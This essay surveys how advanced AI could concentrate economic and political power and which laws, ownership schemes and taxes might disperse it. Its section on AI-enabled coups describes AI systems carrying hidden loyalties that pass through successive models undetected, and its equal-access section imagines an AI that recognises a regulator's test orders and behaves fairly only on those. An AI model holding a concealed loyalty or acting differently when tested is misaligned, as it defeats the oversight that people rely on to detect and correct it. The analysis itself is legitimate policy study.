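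So far, the AI industry has not been able to easily buy the rules it wants. Leading the Future, a political fund that aims to discourage AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that less than three weeks before the November midterm elections, the fund declared no new donations for the quarter, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force. This is encouraging, but it happened while politicians still depended on voters who had jobs and both sides had plenty of money.

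### Drift and seizure

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over economies and states without anyone seeking power. For example, a firm lets AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses better, and competitors that insist on human approval lose customers. A government automates its offices to save money. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to run them, and each of these decisions reduces that need. Growing companies then use their wealth to push the rules and public opinion towards further automation.

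Kulveit and colleagues describe one outcome in which people are richer than now but have less and less say in what the economy does. In a worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though total output is enormous.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters a lot for the mechanism because if progress stopped once AI could do office work but not physical work, Myerson's networkers would lose their jobs, while drivers could still strike and soldiers could refuse orders.

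In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar warn that people could deliberately seize power through AI workforces loyal to one leader, loyalties that nobody else can detect, or a small group's sole access to the most powerful systems. In her interview, Hadshar gives the example of a chief executive who has an AI system build a hidden loyalty into its successor, which does the same to the next one. If the company is one of very few that can supply the government, the executive eventually gains secret control of the government's military and civilian systems. In another example, a head of state openly has government AI trained to be personally loyal, and later cancels an election. AI systems have replaced the officials who might have objected, and these systems may have no way to blow the whistle.

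A hidden loyalty is hard to plant because it has to survive further training and go undetected in every test. An openly loyal AI avoids that difficulty, but other people have to let the leader install it. Hadshar expects drift and seizure to combine. This seems more realistic than either alone, because a plotter has far fewer people to persuade once a society has automated its ministries and police.

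### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), by a Forethought researcher, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment. Most of the risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, because a company has to get past its own government.

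These figures are largely personal judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges, and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Models like this can be very sensitive to their inputs. Suppose a takeover needed four steps to succeed, one after another. If each step had a 60% chance, the takeover would have a 13% chance. At 70% each it would have a 24% chance, and at 80% a 41% chance. Few people could say with confidence whether one of these steps has a 60% or an 80% chance.

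The estimate assumes that both conditions hold, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that would get an overall risk of about 12% from worlds of this kind. It excludes worlds where an AI pursues its own aims. It also excludes an outcome in which a few thousand executives and officials hold control and everybody else has none, though most people would be about as powerless. The ranking, which puts governments ahead of companies, is probably more useful than the percentages because readers can check the reason for it themselves.

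### Would rich countries support everyone anyway?

Rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little or nothing. Pensioners and people too ill to work cannot threaten to strike, but governments mostly pay them anyway. Perhaps voters would demand the same for everybody once AI did the work.

This is a good objection to predictions of mass poverty. In the example above, paying everyone their old wages would cost 60, which is twice what the government collected before AI and two-thirds of what it collects afterwards. But the people who receive support today live among the workers who pay for it, and those workers have parents of their own and expect to grow old. Hadshar points out that rich countries let people in poor countries starve even though preventing it would cost them little. Those people can't vote in the countries that could help them, which suggests that political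 membership matters more than need.

Pensioners vote in large numbers, and they show that a group can keep political power without economic power as long as elections decide who governs. The disagreement is about whether elections would continue to decide that. Kulveit and colleagues warn that state support makes the problem harder, because citizens who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them. A comfortable income also doesn't give citizens control. The government could pay generously for thirty years while making every important decision alone, and citizens would have little leverage if it then halved the payments. Broad ownership of AI would give people an income that depended less on a ruler's goodwill, provided courts still enforced their ownership rights.

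### Could governments stop a company?

A company's data centres stand on some country's land and need its electricity, and the company's executives live where that country's police can arrest them. nonplus's figure for company leaders is low because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

Cotra replies that the advantage could disappear quickly. The leading developers are now only a few months apart, but if AI made AI research ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. Its AI might then be so far ahead that the police and the army had to rely on it, even though it might follow the company's orders instead of theirs. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

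The reply depends heavily on a speed-up of that size and the government not acting in the meantime. New weapons also need factories and materials, which are easier to notice than software. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks it much more likely that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch will have a lot of control over what the AI is trained to do. That would stop the company leader but also bring together a head of government and a leading AI, which is close to one of nonplus's two largest routes. So if this objection is right, rule by a company is less likely, but the risk of extreme concentration of power changes little.

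### Why people might not resist in time

Almost everyone would lose if a handful of people controlled the future, but a shared interest in preventing that does not always lead people to act. Suppose each of a hundred bakers can earn an extra £100 a week by adopting the operator's software. Once more than half have adopted it, the independent flour merchants close, and every baker loses £300 a week to higher flour prices. No single baker is likely to decide whether the merchants survive, so each does better by adopting, and all hundred end up £200 a week worse off.

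Rival companies and countries would find it much harder to agree to hold back than a hundred bakers in one town, because each would have to check that the others were keeping the agreement. The leading organisation could also make separate deals. Hadshar expects powerful organisations to give others things they want in exchange for being allowed to carry on.

To resist, people would also have to understand what was happening. Hadshar worries that technology may change too fast for them to follow, and that powerful people may deliberately add to the confusion. This explains a failure to resist a rapid seizure of power better than a failure to resist a gradual one over decades. If concentration took thirty years, voters in most democracies would have at least six national elections in which to respond. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe the slower process, therefore have to rely more on the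 bakers' problem, in which each step benefits the people who take it. They also argue that the institutions that might organise resistance would be changing at the same time.

AI could also help people resist. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, says Hadshar is enthusiastic about AI tools for making sense of the world and about giving several branches of government access to the best systems. A legislature whose AI was as good as the president's could examine a thousand-page bill overnight and find a clause that postponed the next election. The legislature would need an AI that the president did not control and a supplier willing to keep providing it.

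## Which laws could keep economic decisions in many hands?

Most of the laws that could stop a company from gaining this kind of power already exist in some form. Legislators wrote them for railways, telephone companies and online platforms, and each blocks a different step towards concentration. A much more capable AI would let companies get around most of them. Laws that keep AI developers apart can also hinder safety.

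### Merger control

Merger laws make it harder for a company to gain control by buying its rivals. Section 7 of the US Clayton Act, passed in 1914, bans a company from buying another's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially reduce competition "in any line of commerce". Companies must report large deals in advance and usually wait 30 days while officials decide whether to investigate further. American officials have to persuade a court to stop a deal, whereas the EU and British authorities can prohibit one themselves.

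As Dai pointed out, this test is weak against mergers across industries. American courts have occasionally blocked such deals. In 1967 the Supreme Court made Procter & Gamble give up the bleach maker Clorox, although Procter & Gamble made no bleach. The Court thought that Procter & Gamble might have entered the bleach market by itself, and that its size would discourage smaller firms from competing. An AI developer could plausibly enter almost any business, so by that reasoning it would be a potential competitor in nearly every market. But since the 1970s courts have wanted stronger evidence that the buyer would have entered the market without the merger.

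Merger law also applies only when something like a merger takes place. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its models, without buying the company. The CMA decided that this counted as a merger, and then cleared it. If Microsoft had instead put copies of its own AI to work in a new industry, the CMA could not have reviewed the move as a merger at all. Merger review would also be too slow. At the growth rate in Shulman's example, a firm would double in size during the 30-day wait.

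Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from serving as a director of two large competing companies, but it does not prevent both boards from taking advice from the same AI.

### Competitors that share software: the RealPage case

American landlords have already had an arrangement much like the example of the hundred bakers who share one software operator. RealPage sells software that recommends rents. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), competing landlords sent RealPage private data on applications, new leases, renewals and expected vacancies, and the software used it to recommend rents to all of them. The software also had rules, called guardrails, that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. No landlord had bought another, so merger law did not apply.

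The government sued in August 2024 under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. It argued that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to use the software as designed, knowing this would align its prices with its rivals'. Under this theory, the landlords did not need to have agreed with each other directly.

RealPage and the government filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own data and public data. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data is at least a year old and does not come from a current lease. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price cuts must come with an equal limit on increases. A monitor checks compliance for three years. In July 2026 the landlord Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes,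 accepted similar limits. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) says that officials may also inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own pricing software.

The renters' own class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords has ended, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Some public cases continue, and the attorneys general of Washington, D.C., and four states can still seek fines and court orders, though not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for D.C.'s trial.

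The case shows that competition law can reach control through shared software, but it took over two years from the first lawsuits to get even a proposed federal settlement. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that favours stricter enforcement, who called the settlement a sham because landlords can also fix prices with public data. The remedy may not work against better AI, since a more capable model could infer much of the private data from public listings.

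Price-fixing law also depends on finding an agreement. Suppose each landlord independently buys a general-purpose model and tells it to maximise profit, and every copy works out that rents stay high if nobody cuts them. Tenants would pay as much as if the landlords had conspired, but a court might find that they had not. To cover this case, legislators would have to regulate pricing or limit how many competitors can use the same model.

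### Separating suppliers from their customers

Structural separation bans a company from operating in two connected businesses. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines could put rival mines at a disadvantage. EU electricity law separates the companies that run high-voltage grids from those that generate or sell power, although it lets some countries use weaker arrangements.

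An equivalent rule for AI would stop a model supplier from competing with its customers. Without one, a developer could rent its model to bakeries, learn how they work and then open its own, which is one way it could come to run much of an economy. Neither the United States nor the EU has such a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 has a milder one for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the European Commission designates. They may compete with the businesses that use their platforms, but may not use those businesses' private data to do it. If a gatekeeper systematically breaks the Act, the Commission can order a structural remedy, which could include a break-up, or temporarily ban it from certain acquisitions.

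Companies have got around separation laws before. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned. An AI developer could likewise give one partner early access to its models and take most of the profit.

It is also hard to separate supplying a general-purpose model from competing with the customers who use it. An electricity grid is distinct from a power station, but a model that answers tax questions already competes with the accountants who subscribe to it. A strict ban on competing with customers would therefore prohibit selling the model. A more practical law would let developers sell AI to anyone but bar them from owning banks, farms or factories. It would also have to cover a developer that keeps its best model for its own use, since that developer would have no customers to compete with.

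### Equal terms for every customer

If one supplier is unavoidable, the law can make it serve everyone on the same terms. The US Communications Act of 1934 bans telephone companies from unreasonable discrimination between customers. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to their app stores, search engines and social networks. As adopted, the Act also covers virtual assistants and cloud computing, but this duty does not apply to them, and AI models have no category of their own.

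An equal-access duty prevents an operator from selectively withholding access. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a central hub can enforce its terms by withholding access to the whole network, while a manager can withhold only her own assets. Under the duty, a software operator could not punish a baker for complaining about the fee by closing the baker's account.

The software could still serve a baker worse than others without her noticing. Suppose it finds the cheapest flour 90% of the time for most bakers but only 88% of the time for her. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, she would need to compare about 3,800 of her orders with as many of another baker's. At one order a day, that would take more than ten years. A regulator could send thousands of test orders in an afternoon, but a capable AI might recognise the tests and treat them fairly.

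An AI supplier must also be able to refuse some customers, such as someone who wants help with a biological weapon. But the supplier could cite any safety exception when it wants to refuse a rival. A regulator or court would therefore need to review refusals quickly, because a business that depends on AI may not survive a month without it.

### Moving to another supplier

Customers need less protection from a supplier they can leave. Data portability lets them take their data with them, and interoperability lets products from different companies work together. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to give users free, continuous access to their data, and to let other companies' devices and services work with the gatekeepers' operating systems and virtual assistants. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, lets cloud customers leave on at most two months' notice.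 The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, and switching charges end in January 2027.

These rules address dependence, which comes before most of the other steps towards lasting power. They are weakest when the value lies in what the AI has learned. A baker could take three years of orders and messages to a new supplier, but the Data Act lets a cloud provider withhold its own trade secrets, which might include the part of the system that had adapted to her. Better AI could reduce this problem, because the new supplier's model could read her records overnight and work out much of what the old one had learned.

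Portability does little if nobody else offers a comparable model, and it can speed up concentration by making it easier for customers to switch to the leader. The Data Act partly guards against this. For example, a farmer can have the data from a connected tractor sent to another company, but not to a gatekeeper.

### Decisions reserved for people

Some laws require a person to make certain decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan, unless they consent or another exception applies. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A California law passed in 2024 requires a doctor or another qualified professional, not AI, to make an insurer's decision to refuse treatment as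 medically unnecessary.

These laws keep people in jobs where they can refuse. They also limit how much one headquarters can run, because in Farach's model the time people must spend on decisions limits the size of a manager's team. But the laws do not determine who employs those people. If one company employs every loan officer in the country and dismisses those who disagree with its AI, a human still signs each loan rejection, but the company keeps control. A rule meant to disperse decisions would also have to protect the people who make them from dismissal, as tenure protects judges.

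A law requiring human approval provides no check if the person approves whatever the AI recommends, and overruling the AI becomes harder to justify as it improves. Requiring human decisions also becomes a greater competitive disadvantage. A bank that takes two days to approve a loan because a person must decide will lose business to a foreign bank whose AI takes two seconds.

### What the bills in Congress would do

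At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the three serious bills on frontier AI before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
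|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Tests, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

In this account, all three bills are about safety, and none addresses economic control as a separate problem. A developer whose model passed every safety test could still use it to run most of the country's bakeries, banks and bus companies.

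The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because its limits on the pace of development could stop one developer from pulling far ahead. It would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such research might turn a small lead into a large one, and a ban would slow that process. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

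Safety rules can also increase concentration. If approval costs $20 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford it, while a start-up may never apply. A government that can block any model also has leverage over every developer, which it could use to stop a company from becoming too powerful or to make the company do what the president wants.

### When competition law blocks a safety agreement

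The Sherman Act also applies to AI developers that agree to limit development. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to fix prices or cut output almost automatically. If three developers promised each other not to train a larger model for six months, a judge might treat that as an agreement to cut output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

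Public safety is a poor defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

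In September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini used the same law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. On 12 September, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They will have to prove that the companies made a commitment to each other, not just that their executives publicly supported the same idea.

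The subscribers' argument is worth taking seriously whatever the court decides. Companies that agree on a slowdown also decide how much safety is enough, and they may choose a level that suits them. If the agreement also held back newcomers, it would keep today's leaders in front. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down alone. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

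However, competition can punish a company that slows down alone, and fear of antitrust law can prevent even modest cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that developers may avoid them even when they would clearly help. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say privately that their lawyers' worries are a central reason they do not collaborate more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about attempts to copy their models, but the International Center for Law & Economics says they were unsure how much they could lawfully share.

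US officials made this uncertainty worse at the end of the Biden administration by withdrawing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that had been in place since 2000. Their successors asked for views on new guidelines in February 2026, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular project. According to ProMarket, the department answered quickly during the pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment, though a favourable answer does not rule out a later case. Congress could go further by creating a narrow antitrust exemption. A Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would create one for work on AI security. It could protect companies that share information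 about stolen models, but would probably not cover a general slowdown in AI development.

A law that slowed every developer would avoid the conflict with antitrust law, because companies would not need to agree with each other to slow down. The conflict is therefore sharpest while Congress has not acted and a private agreement is the only quick way to slow down. A narrow antitrust exemption seems reasonable for sharing test results and information about security threats, where companies have little to gain from collusion. But it would be better for a public body to set the terms of a slowdown.

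### Would a break-up speed up the race?

Breaking up a leading AI developer would add a competitor to the race, which could leave less time for safety tests. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rivals. It can spend three months on extra safety tests and still be first. If a court splits it into two equal companies, neither can spend three months on tests without falling behind the other. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that races between companies and between countries make large-scale harm nearly inevitable unless somebody interrupts them.

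But the single developer might not use its six-month lead for safety work. It could enter other industries, or extend its lead until nobody could check it. Rival developers have a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to hire staff who leave in protest. Aguirre also lists concentrated power among the dangers of the race, so he would not accept a monopoly as the way to end it. He proposes legal caps on computing power, which would apply regardless of how many developers there were.

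Most of the other laws do not increase the number of developers. If the winner of the race could not own banks or factories and had to serve every customer on equal terms, winning would be worth less, and developers might take fewer risks to win. Separating developers from the industries they supply could therefore reduce both the concentration of economic power and the danger of the race. Splitting a developer into competitors might reduce that concentration but make the race more dangerous.

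### The cost of falling behind

All these limits would reduce productivity if large, centrally run firms are more productive, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict. A country that kept decisions in many hands might then fall behind its rivals, as Dai argued. American officials already have this rivalry in mind. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration.

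How far a country falls behind depends on whether the limits reduce its output once or slow its growth. If they reduce output by 5% once, and the country then grows as fast as its rivals, it stays 5% behind. If they cut growth from 3% to 2% a year, it is 18% behind after twenty years. If AI raises growth elsewhere to 30% a year and the limits keep growth at home to 20%, the country has less than half its rivals' output after ten years.

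Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model supports only the first kind of loss, because it compares two ways of owning the same cafés. Growth depends more on new technology, and strict limits can help produce it. In 1956 a settlement with the US government made the telephone monopoly Bell license its existing patents for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that other inventors, especially at small and young companies, then built on those patents more. AI could be different, because splitting a developer would also split its computing capacity, and research on the largest models may need all of it in one place. That is a reason to prefer access duties and separation to a break-up, but not a reason to have no limits.

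A country with a large market can also apply its limits to foreign companies. The Digital Markets Act covers any gatekeeper that serves people in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. But a company can respond by withholding its products. In 2024 Apple delayed its new AI features in the EU and blamed the Act's interoperability rules. Most Europeans could easily do without those features until they arrived the following spring, but waiting would be much harder if their hospitals and power stations needed the withheld AI to keep up with those elsewhere.

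## Who should own the productive capital, and would public control be safer?

Competition and access laws restrict what the owners of AI can do with it, but they don't change who owns it. Another approach is to change who owns the robots, data centres and software, so that people keep an income, and perhaps some power, once their labour is worth little. Proposals range from monthly payments to a state that owns everything. They differ most in what people could do if that income stopped.

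### From charity to switching off the robots

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, leave aside how a government would raise money after AGI and ask how it would share it out. They order the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives to citizens:

| Proposal | What a citizen holds | What she could do if the income stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy: the owners of the robots give money away | Nothing | Appeal to the owners |
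| Universal basic income: the government pays everyone cash | A vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the owners | Vote the government out, if elections still decide who governs |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares and distributes the dividends | A vote for the politicians who oversee a large shareholder | Elect a government that would use the fund's votes against the companies' directors |
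| Universal basic capital: each citizen owns shares | Shares in her own name, perhaps with votes | Vote against the directors, sell the shares, or sue if somebody takes them |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines and a device that stops them | Switch the machines off |

The order is only approximate. Trammell and Ho point out that if a democratically run fund used its votes aggressively, it might give citizens more say over companies than millions of separate shareholdings would.

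Alaska has already had a dispute over a payment of this kind. Its state fund, built on oil revenue, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued and lost, because Alaska's Supreme Court held that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year and that the governor can veto it. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised bigger dividends, but legislators have mostly kept payments below what the old formula would have paid, even though these voters had jobs and lived in a working democracy.

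Owning shares directly avoids this problem, but most small shareholders do not vote, and many hold their shares through index funds, whose managers vote for them. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies. If a government gave every citizen units in an index fund, ownership and income would spread out, but a few fund managers could end up with the control right.

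Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly, but include them to show how far the principle could go. People who can no longer strike by withholding their labour could use a switch to withhold their machines. How much that would hurt a company or government depends on how quickly it could build replacements. If a third of citizens switched off a third of all machines, the rest would have to grow by half to make up the loss. That would take about fourteen years in an economy growing at 3% a year, but only seven months if machines could double their own number every year. The switches would also have to be safe from hackers and from whoever writes the machines' software.

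### Why not just give people cash?

Citizens who wanted control over capital could use their basic income to buy shares or a farm. So a government needs a reason to give them capital instead of money, just as it needs a reason to give out food stamps instead of cash. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons.

The first is that people may save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they grew up in a world where they could always go back to work. When Russia privatised state companies in the early 1990s, the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in them. Many people, short of money and unsure what the vouchers were worth, quickly sold them for cash. A scheme that gives people capital may therefore have to stop them selling it.

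Trammell and Ho's second reason is that one person's ownership protects other people. If a few owners could use fleets of self-replicating drones to gain political power, everyone would be safer if many people owned the drones. But someone who sells her shares to pay for a holiday loses almost none of her own protection, because it depends on what millions of others do with their shares. Everyone can reason this way, so people left to themselves would hold too few shares. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects neighbours as well as owners.

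The third reason is economies of scale. Some investments are open only to large investors, so a single fund might earn more than millions of small savers. The fund could also vote all their shares together, and a state could fit kill switches faster than small shareholders could persuade companies to do it. This reason favours a fund over individual shares, the reverse of what the second reason favours.

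Trammell and Ho also think that fears about basic income may be too fatalistic. They cite pensions, and also the fact that rich people already make each other pay tax. Each one's taxes fund the courts that punish the others for cheating, and this could continue when nobody works. Philanthropy could in principle be stable in the same way, if robot owners dealt only with other owners who gave. But a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

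### Would inequality grow without limit?

These proposals would matter less if wealth spread out by itself, but Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that it would become more concentrated after full automation. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars, wasteful heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it.

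Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when rich people save more and hammers become plentiful, each hammer earns less and workers earn more. This has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%. But if robots can swing the hammers, more capital no longer raises wages or lowers its own return, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

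Small differences between owners would then compound. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 18% a year, while the other reinvests half and its wealth grows by 10%. After a century the first family is about 1,100 times as rich as the second. The rich also tend to earn higher returns, because the fastest-growing companies are often private and open only to large investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

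Income and wealth are already unequal. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. The figure for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, compared with 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for share ownership. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and houses don't contribute to robotic production. Trammell and Patel suggest that the figure for incomes might reach about 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to bring in foreign equipment for underused workers.

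The conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, but several of those are doubtful. One is that people remain the owners. If AIs could hold property, the ones told to accumulate it would presumably end up with most of it. One commenter on the essay, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because new kinds of capital will keep appearing and AIs will be better than people at choosing which to buy. Another assumption is that governments will enforce ownership claims of unlimited size, for owners who no longer contribute anything, against machines far more capable than the police.

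Another objection is that voters, if they still controlled the government, could tax extreme fortunes long before one family owned everything. If they had lost control, whoever had taken it would decide who got what, and savings rates would hardly matter. One could also deny that the inequality is bad in itself. A person with excellent health and a thousand times today's income might not mind that somebody else owned a galaxy. That reply is weaker if wealth buys power, as it often has.

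These objections weaken the essay as a forecast, but they don't help its critics on policy, because share ownership and a basic income both depend on someone enforcing them.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy than this suggests. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and that a society could deliberately keep some of that power widely spread, just as people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit. They mention engineered viruses as one way ordinary people might become dangerous. The same commenter replies that a virus threatens people more than data centres, and that a government afraid of its citizens would have a reason to reduce their number. Kill switches avoid part of this objection because they threaten only machines, but a government could still try to disable them.

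### How heavily should governments tax AI's capital?

Economists usually advise against taxing the ordinary return on capital because the tax discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, follow that advice and would mainly tax consumption during a first stage in which AI has replaced most labour but people still consume most of what it makes. Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital, even though it would slow growth, because a flat tax on consumption leaves the same few people owning the capital.

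In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, a consumption tax no longer works because AI systems own the capital and use most of the output for their own purposes, or for a few owners who already have everything they want. People get only what the government takes, so the government has to decide how much to take while the capital is still growing.

In the model, a single AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it spends a fixed fraction on its own aims, which the government cannot tax. The government takes a fraction τ of what is left and gives it to people, and the AI reinvests the rest. People care about the logarithm of their consumption, so a doubling is worth the same to rich and poor, and they count each year β times as much as the year before. Adding up all future years gives

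ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)² + terms that do not depend on τ.

The first term is the gain from taking a bigger slice every year. The second is the loss from slower growth, which builds up over time. The total is highest when

τ = 1 − β,

which is the rate at which people discount the future. If they count next year as 96% as important as this year, the best tax is 4%.

A 10% tax would at first give people two and a half times as much as a 4% tax, but the capital would grow more slowly. After about fourteen years, they would receive less than under the 4% tax, and the gap would widen every year. People who cared less about the future would sensibly choose the higher rate.

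The 4% tax is heavier than it may sound, because the government takes it from the whole stock of capital, not only the year's income. If 100 units of capital become 120 after the AI's own spending, the government takes 4.8 units, about a quarter of the gain.

The AI's productivity does not affect the answer because two effects cancel exactly. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, so they have less need to wait. With other preferences the effects do not cancel. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that if people are less willing to put off consumption, and capital can grow by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%. If capital could double every year, their formula would give 31%. So the 4% rate illustrates the trade-off, and a finance ministry should not treat it as a recommendation.

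The model also assumes that the government can collect the tax, but an AI entity that owned the whole economy might be able to refuse to pay. Other countries could also undercut the tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after around a decade; at 100%, it would take a year. Most of the world would therefore need to agree on the tax. Trammell and Patel admit that AI might make such agreement harder, since a tax haven that attracted enough robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

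### OpenAI's fund and Sanders's bill

A government that owns part of the companies has less need to tax them later, so shares are attractive while companies are still willing to hand some over. In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas that included a public wealth fund. The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", according to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. It would make long-term investments in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to provide the initial money. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the published ideas also include higher taxes on large capital gains, on corporate income and on lasting profits from AI.

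OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page introducing its policy document, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The document proposes a fund that would pay returns to citizens, but the passage on it doesn't specify who would vote the fund's shares. The fund would therefore spread income without necessarily spreading control. Separately, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. A fund that received these shares and never sold any would own about 22% of each company after ten years and about half after 27.

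Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales pay a one-time 50% tax in stock to a sovereign wealth fund (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The fund could not sell the shares, but each year it could pay out 5% of their average value. Sanders expects the first payments to be about $1,000 per person. Paying that to some 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year, so the fund would have to hold about $6.8 trillion in stock and the companies would have to be worth twice that. The money would come from company dividends, although Sanders concedes that many AI firms are not yet profitable. In a July survey, 69% of people supported a transfer of this size (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026).

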